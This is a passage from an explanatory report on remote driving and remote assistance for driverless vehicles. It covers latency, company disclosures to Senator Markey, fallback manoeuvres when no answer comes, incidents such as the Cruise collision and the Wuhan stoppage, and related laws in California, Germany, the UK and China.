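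A *predictive display* makes up for the video delay by showing the remote driver an estimate of the current scene. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026) describes how the idea developed. Early systems used the vehicle's known movement and the camera's geometry to work out how the view would have changed. Displays for road vehicles have mostly added graphics to the delayed video, and newer systems use machine learning to generate frames ahead of it.

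Prediction works best for the car's own movement, because the computer has the car's speed and steering commands. It works less well for the movement of other people. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb after the camera captured the latest frame, the computer can't detect that from the video it has. A realistic generated picture could also make the remote driver too confident that the road is empty.

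Another method predicts where the remote driver wants to go and sends the car a path. The car's own controller follows it, so the steering no longer depends on each small command arriving on time. *A Delay Compensation Framework Based on Eye-Movement for Teleoperated Ground Vehicles* (2023) adds the driver's eye movements to the prediction. Compared with prediction without eye movements, this made the vehicle easier to manoeuvre and reduced the driver's mental load when the delay was longer than 200 milliseconds.

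A simpler option is to slow down. Neumeier developed an algorithm that recommends lower speeds as latency rises, taking into account braking distance, the vehicle ahead and bends. The stopping formula gives a rough idea of how much slower the car must go. At 35 mph, a driver in the car with a reaction time of 1.3 seconds stops in 38 m. To stop in the same distance, a remote driver with an extra half-second of delay can drive no faster than about 30 mph, and one with an extra two seconds no faster than about 21 mph.

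The car has to slow down before the remote driver needs the extra room, so this method works better when quality drops gradually than when it drops suddenly. It also restores only the stopping distance, and a person may still have trouble steering through a narrow gap at the lower speed.

*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports an average glass-to-glass video latency of 202 milliseconds, measured by filming two clocks. At that latency, a car going 30 km/h moves about 1.7 m before the remote driver sees where it was, and it travels further while it waits for the driver's command and responds to it. The paper concludes that remote driving can be safe below 20 km/h (12 mph).

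A car can prepare for a lost link by using a *safe stopping corridor*, the strip of road it would need to brake to a halt. The car continually calculates this strip and marks it on the remote driver's screen. The driver keeps the strip clear, and if the link fails, the car stops within it. At 10 mph, the car needs 1.4 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s², but the corridor must also include the distance it travels before detecting the failure. If detection takes half a second, that adds 2.2 m. The car still needs its own emergency braking in case someone walks into the strip.

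Making the remote driver's seat move like a real car seat appears to help less. *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes an experiment with Delft University of Technology in which this motion gave no measurable benefit in slow driving. It may help at higher speeds, where remote drivers would otherwise not feel hard braking or sharp bends.

### Who uses remote driving?

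Freight yards suit remote driving because vehicles move slowly and the yard's operator controls who enters. *Teleoperated Driving*, an article from the German vehicle inspection company DEKRA, describes a trial by the logistics company DB Schenker and the start-up Fernride. A remote driver used a transfer vehicle to move detachable freight containers around a yard, apparently with good results. The freight company Einride has also recruited remote drivers for its cabless trucks.

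Engineers have tried remote driving over longer distances and at higher speeds on test tracks. At a demonstration by CTAG, a Spanish automotive research centre, an operator in Valencia drove a car in Galicia, on the other side of the country. The project aims to make remote driving safe at high speed even with a poor connection. A demonstration can show that the system works on the day, but the operator of a public service would also need to know how often the link fails over thousands of hours.

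Most of the companies Markey questioned rule out remote driving. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told him its staff cannot control the steering, brakes or accelerator. It says this also prevents an outsider from taking control of a truck remotely. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox also say their remote staff do not drive the vehicles.

Tesla is the exception. According to its letter of 26 March 2026, remote staff can take direct control, but only after they have tried every other available option. The car must be travelling at 2 mph or less when they take over, and the system then limits them to 10 mph. The car's driving system has to grant access, and the software checks the connection and the condition of the car before it accepts commands.

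The letter is somewhat inconsistent about the first limit. Tesla says in one answer that staff can take over at 2 mph or less, and in another that direct control can begin only when the car is stationary. The stricter condition would be easier to defend, because the remote driver would have time to look around before the car moved.

Tesla says remote driving is meant to move a car out of a compromising position without waiting for emergency services or a company employee. Its speed cap greatly reduces the possible harm, since a car at 10 mph has about a twelfth of the kinetic energy it has at 35 mph. With the Luxembourg delay, a remote driver could stop from 10 mph in 9.5 m, or about two car lengths. Tesla's stopping distance may differ, and the company did not give Markey an average or worst-case latency.

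Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has developed a tool that comes close. If a car stops on a high-speed road in the lane next to the shoulder, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move forward out of the lane at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles. As of 17 February 2026, the date of Waymo's letter, nobody had used the tool outside training.

Whether this counts as remote driving depends on who performs the driving task while the car moves. If the ADS still monitors the road and can reject the prompt or stop, the employee is giving it an instruction. If the employee has to judge when the way is clear and when to stop, they are performing part of the driving task, even at low speed.

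Waymo also suggests that, unlike itself, "other U.S. and Chinese companies" use remote driving. Its letter links to a Reuters article about Tesla and a Business Insider guide to taking a robotaxi in China. A competitor's remark based on press articles is weak evidence of what Chinese operators do, and this one does not distinguish between companies.

### Crashes under remote control

Markey asked all seven companies to describe any crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional replied that it had none. Tesla did not answer the question in its letter, although it is the only one that allows its staff to drive remotely under the conditions described above. Waymo treated the details as confidential and pointed to its public crash reports. May Mobility and Zoox also referred to reports filed with NHTSA.

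Tesla also did not say how often its staff take direct control. To calculate a crash rate, an outsider would need both the number of crashes and the number of miles or manoeuvres under remote control. A handful of crashes could be a serious problem in fifty remote manoeuvres, but much less of one in fifty thousand.

### A quick rescue with a new deadline

The argument for remote driving is that a stranded car can do harm while it waits for help. A remote driver can move it 45 m in ten seconds at 10 mph, whereas an employee would need minutes to reach it. In that time, the car can delay an ambulance or, if it has stopped just beyond a blind bend, cause a collision.

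Waymo objects that remote driving is far more sensitive to latency than remote advice is. A remote driver needs a good connection throughout the manoeuvre, including when a cyclist appears from behind a van. The car may have been safe while it was stopped and waiting for help, so driving it remotely replaces an asynchronous decision with a series of synchronous ones.

Driving slowly reduces this problem less on a motorway than on a city street. At 2 mph, a car takes about 17 seconds to move 15 m, while a vehicle approaching at 65 mph covers nearly 500 m. Moving the car is still better than leaving it in the lane for half an hour. But the remote driver has to see far enough behind the car to choose a gap, and the fault that stopped the car may also have affected its cameras or connection.

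## When do cars ask a remote person for advice, and how does a request work?

In remote assistance, the ADS still makes the decisions that have a deadline, such as braking for a cyclist. The remote agent helps with less urgent questions, such as which lane is open or how to get around an obstacle.

### One request, step by step

Waymo has published a video of one of these exchanges. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a remote agent suggested a route, but the car waited because its automated driving system had detected a cyclist who would soon be in the way. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space. The agent then suggested that the car rejoin the road, and it did.

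Before an agent can suggest anything, the ADS first has to recognise that help would be useful. Waymo's cars send a request when a scene is ambiguous, even if the ADS could confidently carry on alone. Waymo says its agents do not watch the cars for signs of trouble. At Tesla, passengers can also ask for help.

The car then needs something to do while it waits for a reply. Motional's cars typically stop, or are already moving very slowly, when they contact an agent. Waymo's cars can keep driving, but may stop if the automated driving system determines that stopping is safest.

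The request contains a question or a plan. A Waymo car approaching oddly placed cones may ask the agent to confirm which lane they close. A Motional car sends a description of the situation and a proposed plan, and the agent approves the plan or suggests another. Approving a good plan should take less time than drawing a path from scratch, but neither company gives times for either.

Waymo's system then matches the request with a free agent certified for that type of task. The most complex work, such as responding to a collision or talking to the police, goes to a specialist Event Response Team in the US. A difficult request could therefore wait even when less qualified agents are free.

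The agent looks at the scene through the car's cameras. Waymo's agents also see a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and they can rewind the video to check, for example, whether a van has just pulled up or was already there. Agents can answer by marking a lane as closed, asking the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complicated cases, proposing a path.

When the answer arrives, the ADS checks it against current sensor data. May Mobility says its ADS can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. If the ADS accepts the suggestion, it carries out the manoeuvre itself, and the agent becomes available to another car.

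The cyclist video shows why this check is useful. The choice of route was asynchronous, and the agent's suggestion was still good after the delay. The ADS then used live sensor data to decide synchronously when to set off.

However, the check catches outdated answers better than answers that were wrong from the start. A car can detect a cyclist in its path whatever the agent advised. But if it asked about the cones because the ADS could not tell which lane they closed, the ADS has little basis for rejecting a wrong reply. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raises a similar doubt, citing a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

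### What the requests are about

The companies describe these uses in their letters to Markey and in Waymo's 2024 account:

| Use | Company | Is the car stopped? | Does the request block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming which lane is closed at roadworks | Waymo | Not at first | No, the ADS keeps making its own decisions |
| Getting through a blocked pick-up or drop-off area | Motional | Yes | Yes, unless the traffic clears first |
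| Passing or avoiding an emergency scene | Motional | Stopped or moving very slowly | Probably, while the agent assesses the scene |
| Finding a path around an obstacle | Waymo, Motional | Often | Only if the ADS cannot find its own way |
| Dealing with an unusual road closure | Aurora | Not necessarily | No, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre if no answer comes |
| Confirming that a collision has happened | Waymo | Not necessarily | No, the car pulls over with or without an answer |
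| Checking the cabin for people or mess | Waymo | Probably, between trips | It may delay the next trip, but not the driving |

Of these companies, only Motional states how fast its cars are usually moving when they contact an agent. The entries for Waymo and Aurora are partly inferred from how the companies describe each task.

A request can also start as non-blocking and become blocking. A car at 35 mph that detects the cones from 100 m away has about five seconds before it must brake hard. If the ADS has neither received an answer nor found a safe option itself by then, the car has to stop and wait for the answer.

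The collision alert avoids this problem because the car can pull over without a reply. Waymo designed the alert to reach an agent in about 100 milliseconds, and the agent's confirmation can affect later steps, such as whether someone calls the emergency services.

The kinds of help cars need may change as their software improves. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual static obstacles. That share has since fallen to about 6%, which the company attributes to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance.

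The fall is good evidence that the mix of requests has changed, but Motional does not say how many requests there were. Suppose its cars made 100 requests in 2022, 90 of them about static obstacles. The figures would fit a total of about 11 requests now, if the number of other requests stayed at 10, or an unchanged total of 100, if the number of other requests rose to 94. If the easier problems disappeared first, the remaining requests may take longer to answer.

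### How the companies differ

At Motional and May Mobility, the agent mostly approves or changes the car's plan. May Mobility's agents can approve driving choices that take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". These are requests for permission, so at least the unusual manoeuvre probably has to wait until someone answers.

Waymo's agents more often supply information that the ADS lacks. Zoox's agents, called TeleGuidance tacticians, may assess a scene or suggest a path. Nuro says only that its agents provide "limited, structured input" in unusual or ambiguous situations, and gives no example.

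Aurora compares its agents to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Under its safety requirements, a missing reply should not affect the truck's safety, whatever the reason. This is especially important on a freeway, where stopping in its lane to wait for advice could cause a crash.

Zoox says its staff monitor the fleet, while Waymo says its agents do not continuously monitor any vehicles. Zoox's monitoring would probably not count as remote driving under the British definition, because its agents give guidance only after the ADS requests it and the company does not rely on them to prevent collisions.

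All six companies say the ADS stays in control and can refuse unsafe advice, but they are describing how the systems should work, not reporting test results. Markey's office notes that Motional typically has a person in the car to supervise, so Motional's experience is weaker evidence of how well remote assistance works in an empty car.

### Latency and response time

Markey's investigation produced several figures for latency, the time that messages spend travelling, but only one rough figure for the whole response time.

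The table combines the one-way latencies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published with the average response time from Waymo's letter:

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst-case one-way latency | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not given | "A matter of seconds" for all centres together |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | Not given | See above |
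| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not given | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms | Not given |
| Aurora | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The latency figures are not strictly comparable. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives its two latencies as medians, so half of all messages take longer, while May Mobility gives the range in which its latency generally falls.

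Markey had asked how long it takes for a person to start work on a car's request, and how long the car then takes to act on the person's input. The first of these times includes any wait in a queue. The companies that gave figures mostly reported network delays instead. Waymo pointed out the difference and added its average response time. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports Markey's finding that response times varied across the industry, but the published figures show only that latency varied.

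The round trip to Waymo's agents abroad takes 0.2 seconds longer than to those in the US, which is a small difference for remote advice. If an answer from the US takes ten seconds in total, a car travelling at 35 mph covers 156 m in that time. The extra 0.2 seconds adds about 3 m.

Markey's office treats the higher latency abroad as a safety risk and as evidence against Waymo's claim that physical distance matters less than the network. Waymo replies that its two US locations are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Both could be right if distance matters little within the US but more across the Pacific. But an extra tenth of a second each way is a weak argument against overseas advice when the agent needs several seconds to give it. Differences in agents' training or familiarity with local roads could matter more.

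Markey's office also acknowledges that neither research nor any federal standard has identified a latency at which remote *assistance* becomes dangerous.

### Why the average is not enough

Some waits can be very long even when the average is a few seconds. Suppose an office answers 99 out of 100 requests in five seconds and the remaining one in five minutes. Its average is about eight seconds, but if its cars made 10,000 requests a day, 100 requests would take five minutes.

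The average also depends on which requests the office counts. Checking a cabin for a forgotten passenger may be quick, but finding a path through an emergency scene may be slow. If 90% of answers take four seconds and 10% take 40 seconds, the average is 7.6 seconds, which is a poor guide to how long a car stuck at the emergency scene will wait.

Waymo's average may understate how long an agent typically takes, because it measures the time from the request to the delivery of advice. If the ADS resolves a question before the agent replies, there may be no delivery to count. This is more likely when the agent is slow, so the average could leave out many of the slowest cases. The slow reply is harmless in those cases because the car has already carried on.

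To judge whether a car can safely wait, an outsider would need the longest response times, or at least the time within which 99% of answers arrive, with separate figures for cars stopped in traffic. At least some companies have relevant records. Motional assesses its agents partly on how long they take to connect to a car and resolve its request, and Waymo measures how long its agents take to handle each request.

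### How often do cars ask?

None of the seven companies told Markey how often its cars request help. Their letters give various reasons:

- Waymo says the figures are trade secrets that would show competitors its engineering progress and plans for growth. It also says the raw number is not material to how well the ADS performs.
- May Mobility says its rate keeps changing as the technology improves, and that companies measure it differently, so the numbers could mislead. It also treats them as confidential.
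- Tesla leaves the question out of its letter and says that some answers would reveal trade secrets.
- Nuro says the details Markey requested could create security vulnerabilities, compromise privacy or disclose confidential information.
- Aurora says the frequency varies and that it is confident in its procedures.

Motional and Zoox give neither a rate nor a specific reason for withholding it.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, has a less flattering explanation for the refusals. She told Wired that the figures would make clear "how not-capable these systems really are", according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*. That motive is plausible, but the refusals alone do not show that the rates are high. A company with a low rate might also want to hide its progress from competitors, although it would have more to gain from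 publishing.

Waymo says its ADS resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers. This fits its practice of sending requests even when the ADS could confidently proceed. If Waymo's claim is true, the cars depend on people less than the total number of requests suggests.

But "vast majority" could mean 80%, which would leave 200 of every 1,000 requests still needing an answer, or 99%, which would leave only 10. The claim also does not show whether the ADS resolved its questions correctly, or how long the cars stood still before it did. Waymo says it tracks request rates by city and time of day, so it could presumably give a more precise figure.

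In a letter to NHTSA, Markey (2026) argues that the companies' silence raises questions about how autonomous their cars really are. But under J3016, a car's level of automation does not depend on how often it asks for advice. A car that asks for help at every junction can still be Level 4, as long as it performs the whole driving task and can reach a minimal risk condition without a person. Such a car would work poorly as a taxi and might often hold up traffic.

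The effect on traffic depends on the rate of blocking requests and the response time. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week. If, for illustration, they made one blocking request per 1,000 miles and each took ten seconds to answer, the fleet would spend a total of about 11 hours a week waiting. At one request per 100 miles, the total would be about 111 hours. Waymo says its request rate per mile has fallen materially over time, but without a starting figure, nobody outside the company can tell which case is closer to the actual rate.

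A more useful disclosure would separate requests into three groups: those the ADS resolved alone, those an agent answered while the car kept moving, and those that kept the car stopped. This would address Waymo's objection that the raw total is misleading. The commercial objection would remain, but a regulator could collect the data and publish only summaries.

### The industry's best practice

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme under SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, issued its best practice for remote assistance in 2023. Aurora, which led the effort to define the function, says the document treats remote assistance as information or advice. The automated driving system (ADS) alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely. The document also gives guidance on training and responding to requests.

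In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme against this best practice and spent several days at one of Waymo's remote assistance facilities. Waymo says the auditors checked whether its agents' work counts as remote assistance rather than remote driving, and confirmed that its policies and practices follow the best practice.

The audit is better evidence than a company's description of itself, because the auditors saw agents being trained and at work. But neither Waymo nor Aurora describes the best practice as setting a maximum latency or response time, regulating which country agents work in, or requiring companies to publish request rates. So a company could apparently pass the audit and still have some very long waits.

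### Laws and bills since the investigation

Senator Edward J. Markey published his findings on 31 March 2026 and promised a bill that would set standards for latency, reporting, and the location and qualifications of remote agents (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He does not appear to have introduced it by early October. He also asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff.

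Markey had introduced a narrower bill, the AV Safety Data Act, before the investigation began. It would make companies report their mileage, unplanned stoppages and certain injuries, according to a January statement from his office (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Data on stoppages could reveal some of the harm from long waits, even without a count of requests.

California has gone further with SB 1246, which became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2028 (CalMatters, *SB 1246*, 2026). It will require remote drivers to be in the US and hold a licence valid in California. The official summary does not extend this rule to remote assistants, so Waymo could apparently keep using agents in the Philippines as long as they only advise.

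The distinction emerged as the bill changed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version also required remote assistants to be in the US and hold a California licence, and companies had to keep a set ratio of remote staff to cars. In *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, Reason Foundation objected that an early draft placed the same demands on assistants and remote drivers, though their work is very different. The objection has some merit on latency, which matters much more in remote driving. It is weaker on knowledge of local traffic rules, which an assistant may need to give correct advice.

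The law's official summary includes no latency limit, but the law requires enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. Companies must also send the state quarterly data on crashes, obstructions, immobilised vehicles and requests from emergency officials. They must record response times only for the local technicians who go to the car in person, so those figures might not include a car that stands for a minute before a remote agent answers.

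Congress is considering stricter rules for driverless trucks. In May 2026, a House of Representatives committee voted 62–2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a transport bill that would create a federal framework for these trucks. The full House had not yet voted when Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) described the bill in mid-June in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. The bill would make the existing federal requirement to report incidents permanent for driverless trucks, but the three lawyers mention no latency limit and no duty to report requests for advice.

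It is less clear which remote agents the bill would cover. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* says remote assistants would have to be in the US and hold a licence for commercial vehicles. Peters and colleagues describe a narrower group, assistants who perform "covered aspects of the dynamic driving task". Under J3016, an assistant who only gives advice performs none of that task.

The difference matters to Aurora, whose agents all work in the US but need only a basic driver's licence. If the bill covers them, they would need commercial licences. Time spent monitoring a truck could also count towards the legal limit on driving hours, and they currently work 12-hour shifts.

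## What does the car do when no answer comes?

The car may get no answer because all the remote agents are busy, the mobile network drops out, or an agent sees the scene but can't solve the problem remotely. The car then has to bring itself to a stable stop, called its minimal risk condition. The driving that gets it there is called a *minimal risk manoeuvre*.

Both terms describe what the car does without specifying where it stops. A car stopped in a parking bay and one stopped in the middle lane of a motorway can both be in a minimal risk condition, although other drivers are far more likely to hit the second.

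### Three ways to stop

The car can drive on to a safe place such as a car park, pull onto the shoulder, or stop in its lane. These are examples from proposed guidance for a new UN regulation on automated driving, as summarized in *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Under the guidance, the car should finish fully stopped with its parking brake on, but it does not have to get there in a particular way.

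Driving on to a safe place is usually the best choice for everyone on the road, but it needs the most from the car. This table gives illustrative figures for a car travelling at 65 mph that brakes gently, at 4 m/s²:

| Manoeuvre | What the car must still be able to do | Distance and time |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on to a motorway exit 2 miles ahead | Nearly everything: locate itself, watch the traffic on all sides, plan, steer, brake and accelerate | 3,200 m, 111 seconds |
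| Pull onto the shoulder (a lane change of 5 seconds, then braking) | See beside and behind it, find a clear stretch of shoulder, steer and brake | 251 m, 12 seconds |
| Stop in lane | Brake, and steer well enough to stay in the lane | 106 m, 7 seconds |

Even stopping in lane requires some steering. On a bend with a radius of 500 m, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² without steering ends up about 11 m to the side, or three lanes away. Braking at 7 m/s² reduces the drift to about one lane but gives the driver behind less time to react. A car that has lost its cameras therefore needs a backup, such as a second set of sensors or a stored picture of the road ahead.

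A lost connection does not remove any of the abilities in the table. If the car's sensors, computer and brakes still work, it can choose the best of the three manoeuvres, so stopping in a traffic lane because the network failed is a design choice. An unanswered question can be harder to deal with, because the car may have asked it after failing to find a way forward.

The car also loses its better options as it waits. Suppose the car in the table asks about a lane closure 400 m ahead. It can wait about 5 seconds and still have room to pull onto the shoulder. After about 10 seconds, it can only stop in its lane. A car should therefore stop waiting while it can still reach a good place to stop, well before the last moment it could brake in time.

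### When the person inside has to take over

A Level 3 car can request that its driver take over before it stops. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems, calls this request a transition demand. If the driver does not take over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally at least ten seconds after the demand began. The car may start the manoeuvre at once if the system or the vehicle has a severe failure.

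The car keeps driving during those ten seconds. It then slows down with its hazard lights on, normally at no more than 4 m/s². Amendments raised the maximum speed for these systems from 60 to 130 km/h and allow suitably equipped cars to change lanes during the manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 m during the ten seconds and another 163 m while braking, so it stops more than half a kilometre after the first warning.

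The ten seconds act as a timeout. For this to work, even a Level 3 car must be able to drive without human help for about 19 seconds, including the time it takes to brake.

In a Level 4 car, the ADS performs the fallback itself, and a passenger can sleep through it. A remote agent may still suggest a better place to stop, as long as the car does not depend on the suggestion.

### What the companies promise

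If no reply comes, one of Aurora's trucks might pull off the freeway, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*. The other companies' letters to Markey vary in how much they explain:

| Company | If no agent can help | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway | The same |
| Motional | The car stays in a minimal risk condition, and the company may send staff | The car moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and makes a controlled stop |
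| Nuro | Not given | The car comes to a "safe state" |
| Waymo | The ADS keeps making its own decisions | The car can drive on to find a suitable place to pull over |
| Zoox | The ADS can reach a minimal risk condition alone, for example by pulling over | The ADS can keep operating fully |
| May Mobility | Not given | Not given |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |

None of the companies reports how often its vehicles have used these fallbacks, or how long a car tries to reconnect before it stops trying. Losing the signal for five seconds under a bridge is probably no reason to end a trip. Nuro's "safe state" could mean stopping in a parking bay or in a traffic lane.

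Motional says it stops a car that loses its connection "out of an abundance of caution" and to keep track of its fleet. One reason to stop is that a company that has lost contact with a car cannot help a sick passenger or talk to a police officer beside it. But a stopped car may block the road, and cars that share a failed network may all stop at about the same time. Zoox's description leaves more room for the car to finish its trip, though the company does not say whether it would.

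If an agent's suggestion arrives late, after the car has started to pull over, the car should not swing back into traffic to follow it. May Mobility says its system blocks expired commands, which should help prevent this.

After a collision, Waymo's cars pull over without waiting for an agent's confirmation. This clears the lane quickly, but the ADS must judge by itself whether the car can safely move.

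### The Cruise collision

A robotaxi from Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, got that judgment wrong in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked but still hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

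Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's January 2024 report, which included a technical review by the engineering consultancy Exponent, found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Moving to the kerb would have been sensible after a minor knock from another car. The ADS could still do the steering and braking that pulling over requires, so the manoeuvre failed because of the misclassification.

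Once the robotaxi had stopped, the decision whether to move could have been asynchronous. The car was on a city street, at the scene of a crash, and staying put would mainly have delayed traffic. A person could have checked the cameras or walked up to the car. On a motorway, staying put might have endangered the woman, because another vehicle could have hit her and the car.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and said the new version would have kept the car stationary in that crash.

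Waymo promises that its cars will pull over without confirmation, but its letter does not explain how a car rules out a person underneath. In Santa Monica, Waymo's car moved to the kerb only some time after the impact, with directions from a remote agent. That was safer than what the Cruise car did, though one crash cannot establish how Waymo's cars behave in general.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan and stayed where they were. Police began receiving reports of blocked roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

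Chinese media put the number of cars at about 100 or more, but the police did not give a total. The police reported no injuries, although videos online appeared to show that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. He called customer service several times and got no answer. After about half an hour, he heard a recorded message attributing the stop to a "network issue". He could open the doors, but he stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing nearby. The trip, which usually takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

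Lu's car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. If his account is right, the car could still move and had apparently been waiting in traffic for help. That amounts to a blocking request in a place where a fast-moving vehicle could hit the car before an answer came.

#### What caused it?

In a statement early the next morning, the police said they suspected a system failure. Neither they nor Baidu appears to have published a fuller account since.

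Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that because so many cars stopped together, a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central computers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), states as fact that the cars lost their link to the cloud and that this triggered a "minimum risk" strategy of stopping on the spot. It cites no investigation or named source for this.

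The recorded message in Lu's car is only weak evidence of a lost link, because a company may use the same message for several kinds of fault. The exact cause is unconfirmed, since a faulty software update or a crash in the central computers could also stop many cars at once.

If the cars lost only their connection, their sensors and brakes would still have worked, and they should have been able to look for a safer place to stop. Zhu similarly said the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. The risk on an elevated road is considerable, because fast-moving drivers need a long distance to stop and many such roads have no shoulder.

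#### How the authorities responded

China suspended new licences for driverless vehicles, according to unnamed people quoted by Bloomberg in *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (The Straits Times). The suspension kept companies from adding robotaxis, starting new tests or expanding to new cities. The same people said that three government agencies had called a meeting with officials from cities with robotaxis, and that Baidu's Wuhan service had stopped during an investigation.

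Reuters could not immediately verify the licence freeze, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*, but it did report that the authorities had ordered local governments to inspect their own road tests. China was allowing robotaxis again by 23 July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). It is less clear whether Baidu has restarted in Wuhan, where most of its cars were still parked under covers on 9 July, according to the Phoenix commentary.

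A more lasting response may come from China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. According to the Phoenix commentary, the draft that officials completed in June requires the car to handle an unstable connection or failed remote help with its own systems, rather than leaving the problem to remote staff. If the lost-link theory is correct, this rule addresses what went wrong.

The government published the final standard, GB 44721, on 30 July (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Under the standard, a Level 3 car whose driver does not take over should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, but may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The standard applies to new models from July 2027 and to all models from July 2028.

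### The Austin shooting

A stopped car can also cause harm when nothing in it has failed. In March 2026, after a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, a Waymo robotaxi was picking up a passenger near the scene. It attempted a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, with an ambulance behind it.

Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* uses a bystander's video to time the delay. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the recording and scanned a QR code on the car to contact Waymo. About 30 seconds later, he could get into the driver's seat. He and Waymo's staff then took nearly another minute to switch off the ADS, after which he drove the car into a parking garage.

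Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance looked for another route, and police said the incident had no serious consequences. Austin's ambulance service said its crews are trained to deal with driverless cars that stop responding.

Waymo can fairly argue that three minutes is short for a driverless car in such chaos, and that human drivers can also block a road when they panic. But a human driver can respond to someone shouting through the window, while the bystanders in the video could only shout at the car. Resolving the problem also occupied a police officer for well over a minute at the scene of a mass shooting.

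Neither a minimal risk condition nor a remote agent solved the problem. The car was already stationary, so the fallback could not help, and the agents could advise the ADS but not drive the car out of the way. A company that allows remote driving could perhaps have moved it sooner, if someone had been free and the connection had been good.

The car could have taken a minute to work out its U-turn without doing much harm until the ambulance arrived, but after that each second of delay mattered to people the car could not see.

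### What the law requires

Under the rules in California, Germany and the United Kingdom, a driverless car is expected to stop safely without help, but the rules differ on lost connections and emergency access.

To get a permit for driverless cars in California, a company must show that the cars can reach a minimal risk condition without a driver and that a communication link connects them with remote staff. It must also give the emergency services a plan explaining how to contact those staff, switch off the automated driving system and move the vehicle.

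California's AB 1777 added stronger duties from 1 July 2026. Companies must run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and fit each car with a two-way voice device so that an officer beside it can talk to a remote person. Officials can also send an electronic message marking an area as closed, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. In a case like Austin's, such a message could keep more robotaxis away, but an ambulance already blocked by one could still be held up for two minutes or more.

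There is no equivalent national rule. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists emergency responders and remote assistance among the possible chapters. The agency is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act requires an autonomous vehicle to put itself into a minimal risk condition if it loses its radio link to the *technical supervisor*, the person who oversees it from a distance and can approve manoeuvres. The Act defines this condition as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on, which rules out a policy of stopping wherever the car happens to be.

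But German law also requires a car to end its trip when the link breaks, even if it could have kept driving without it. A citywide network failure could therefore make many cars pull over at once. Where they stopped and how many spaces were free would then matter a great deal.

Once a vehicle has stopped in this way, the technical supervisor must contact the passengers without delay and take steps to protect other traffic. An office that left a passenger on an elevated road for half an hour with only a recorded message would probably not meet the duty to contact passengers.

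In the United Kingdom, if a car can ask the person inside to take over, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the car to give enough warning and to handle the situation safely if that person does not respond. The Act leaves most technical details to later regulations, and the government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

For trips with nobody in charge on board, a licensed operator must detect problems and respond to them. The Act doesn't set a time limit for doing so or specify a manoeuvre for a lost connection. The authorities must consult the emergency services that a driverless passenger service is likely to affect substantially before they grant it a permit. This could lead to good access arrangements but doesn't guarantee them.

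#### The new UN regulation

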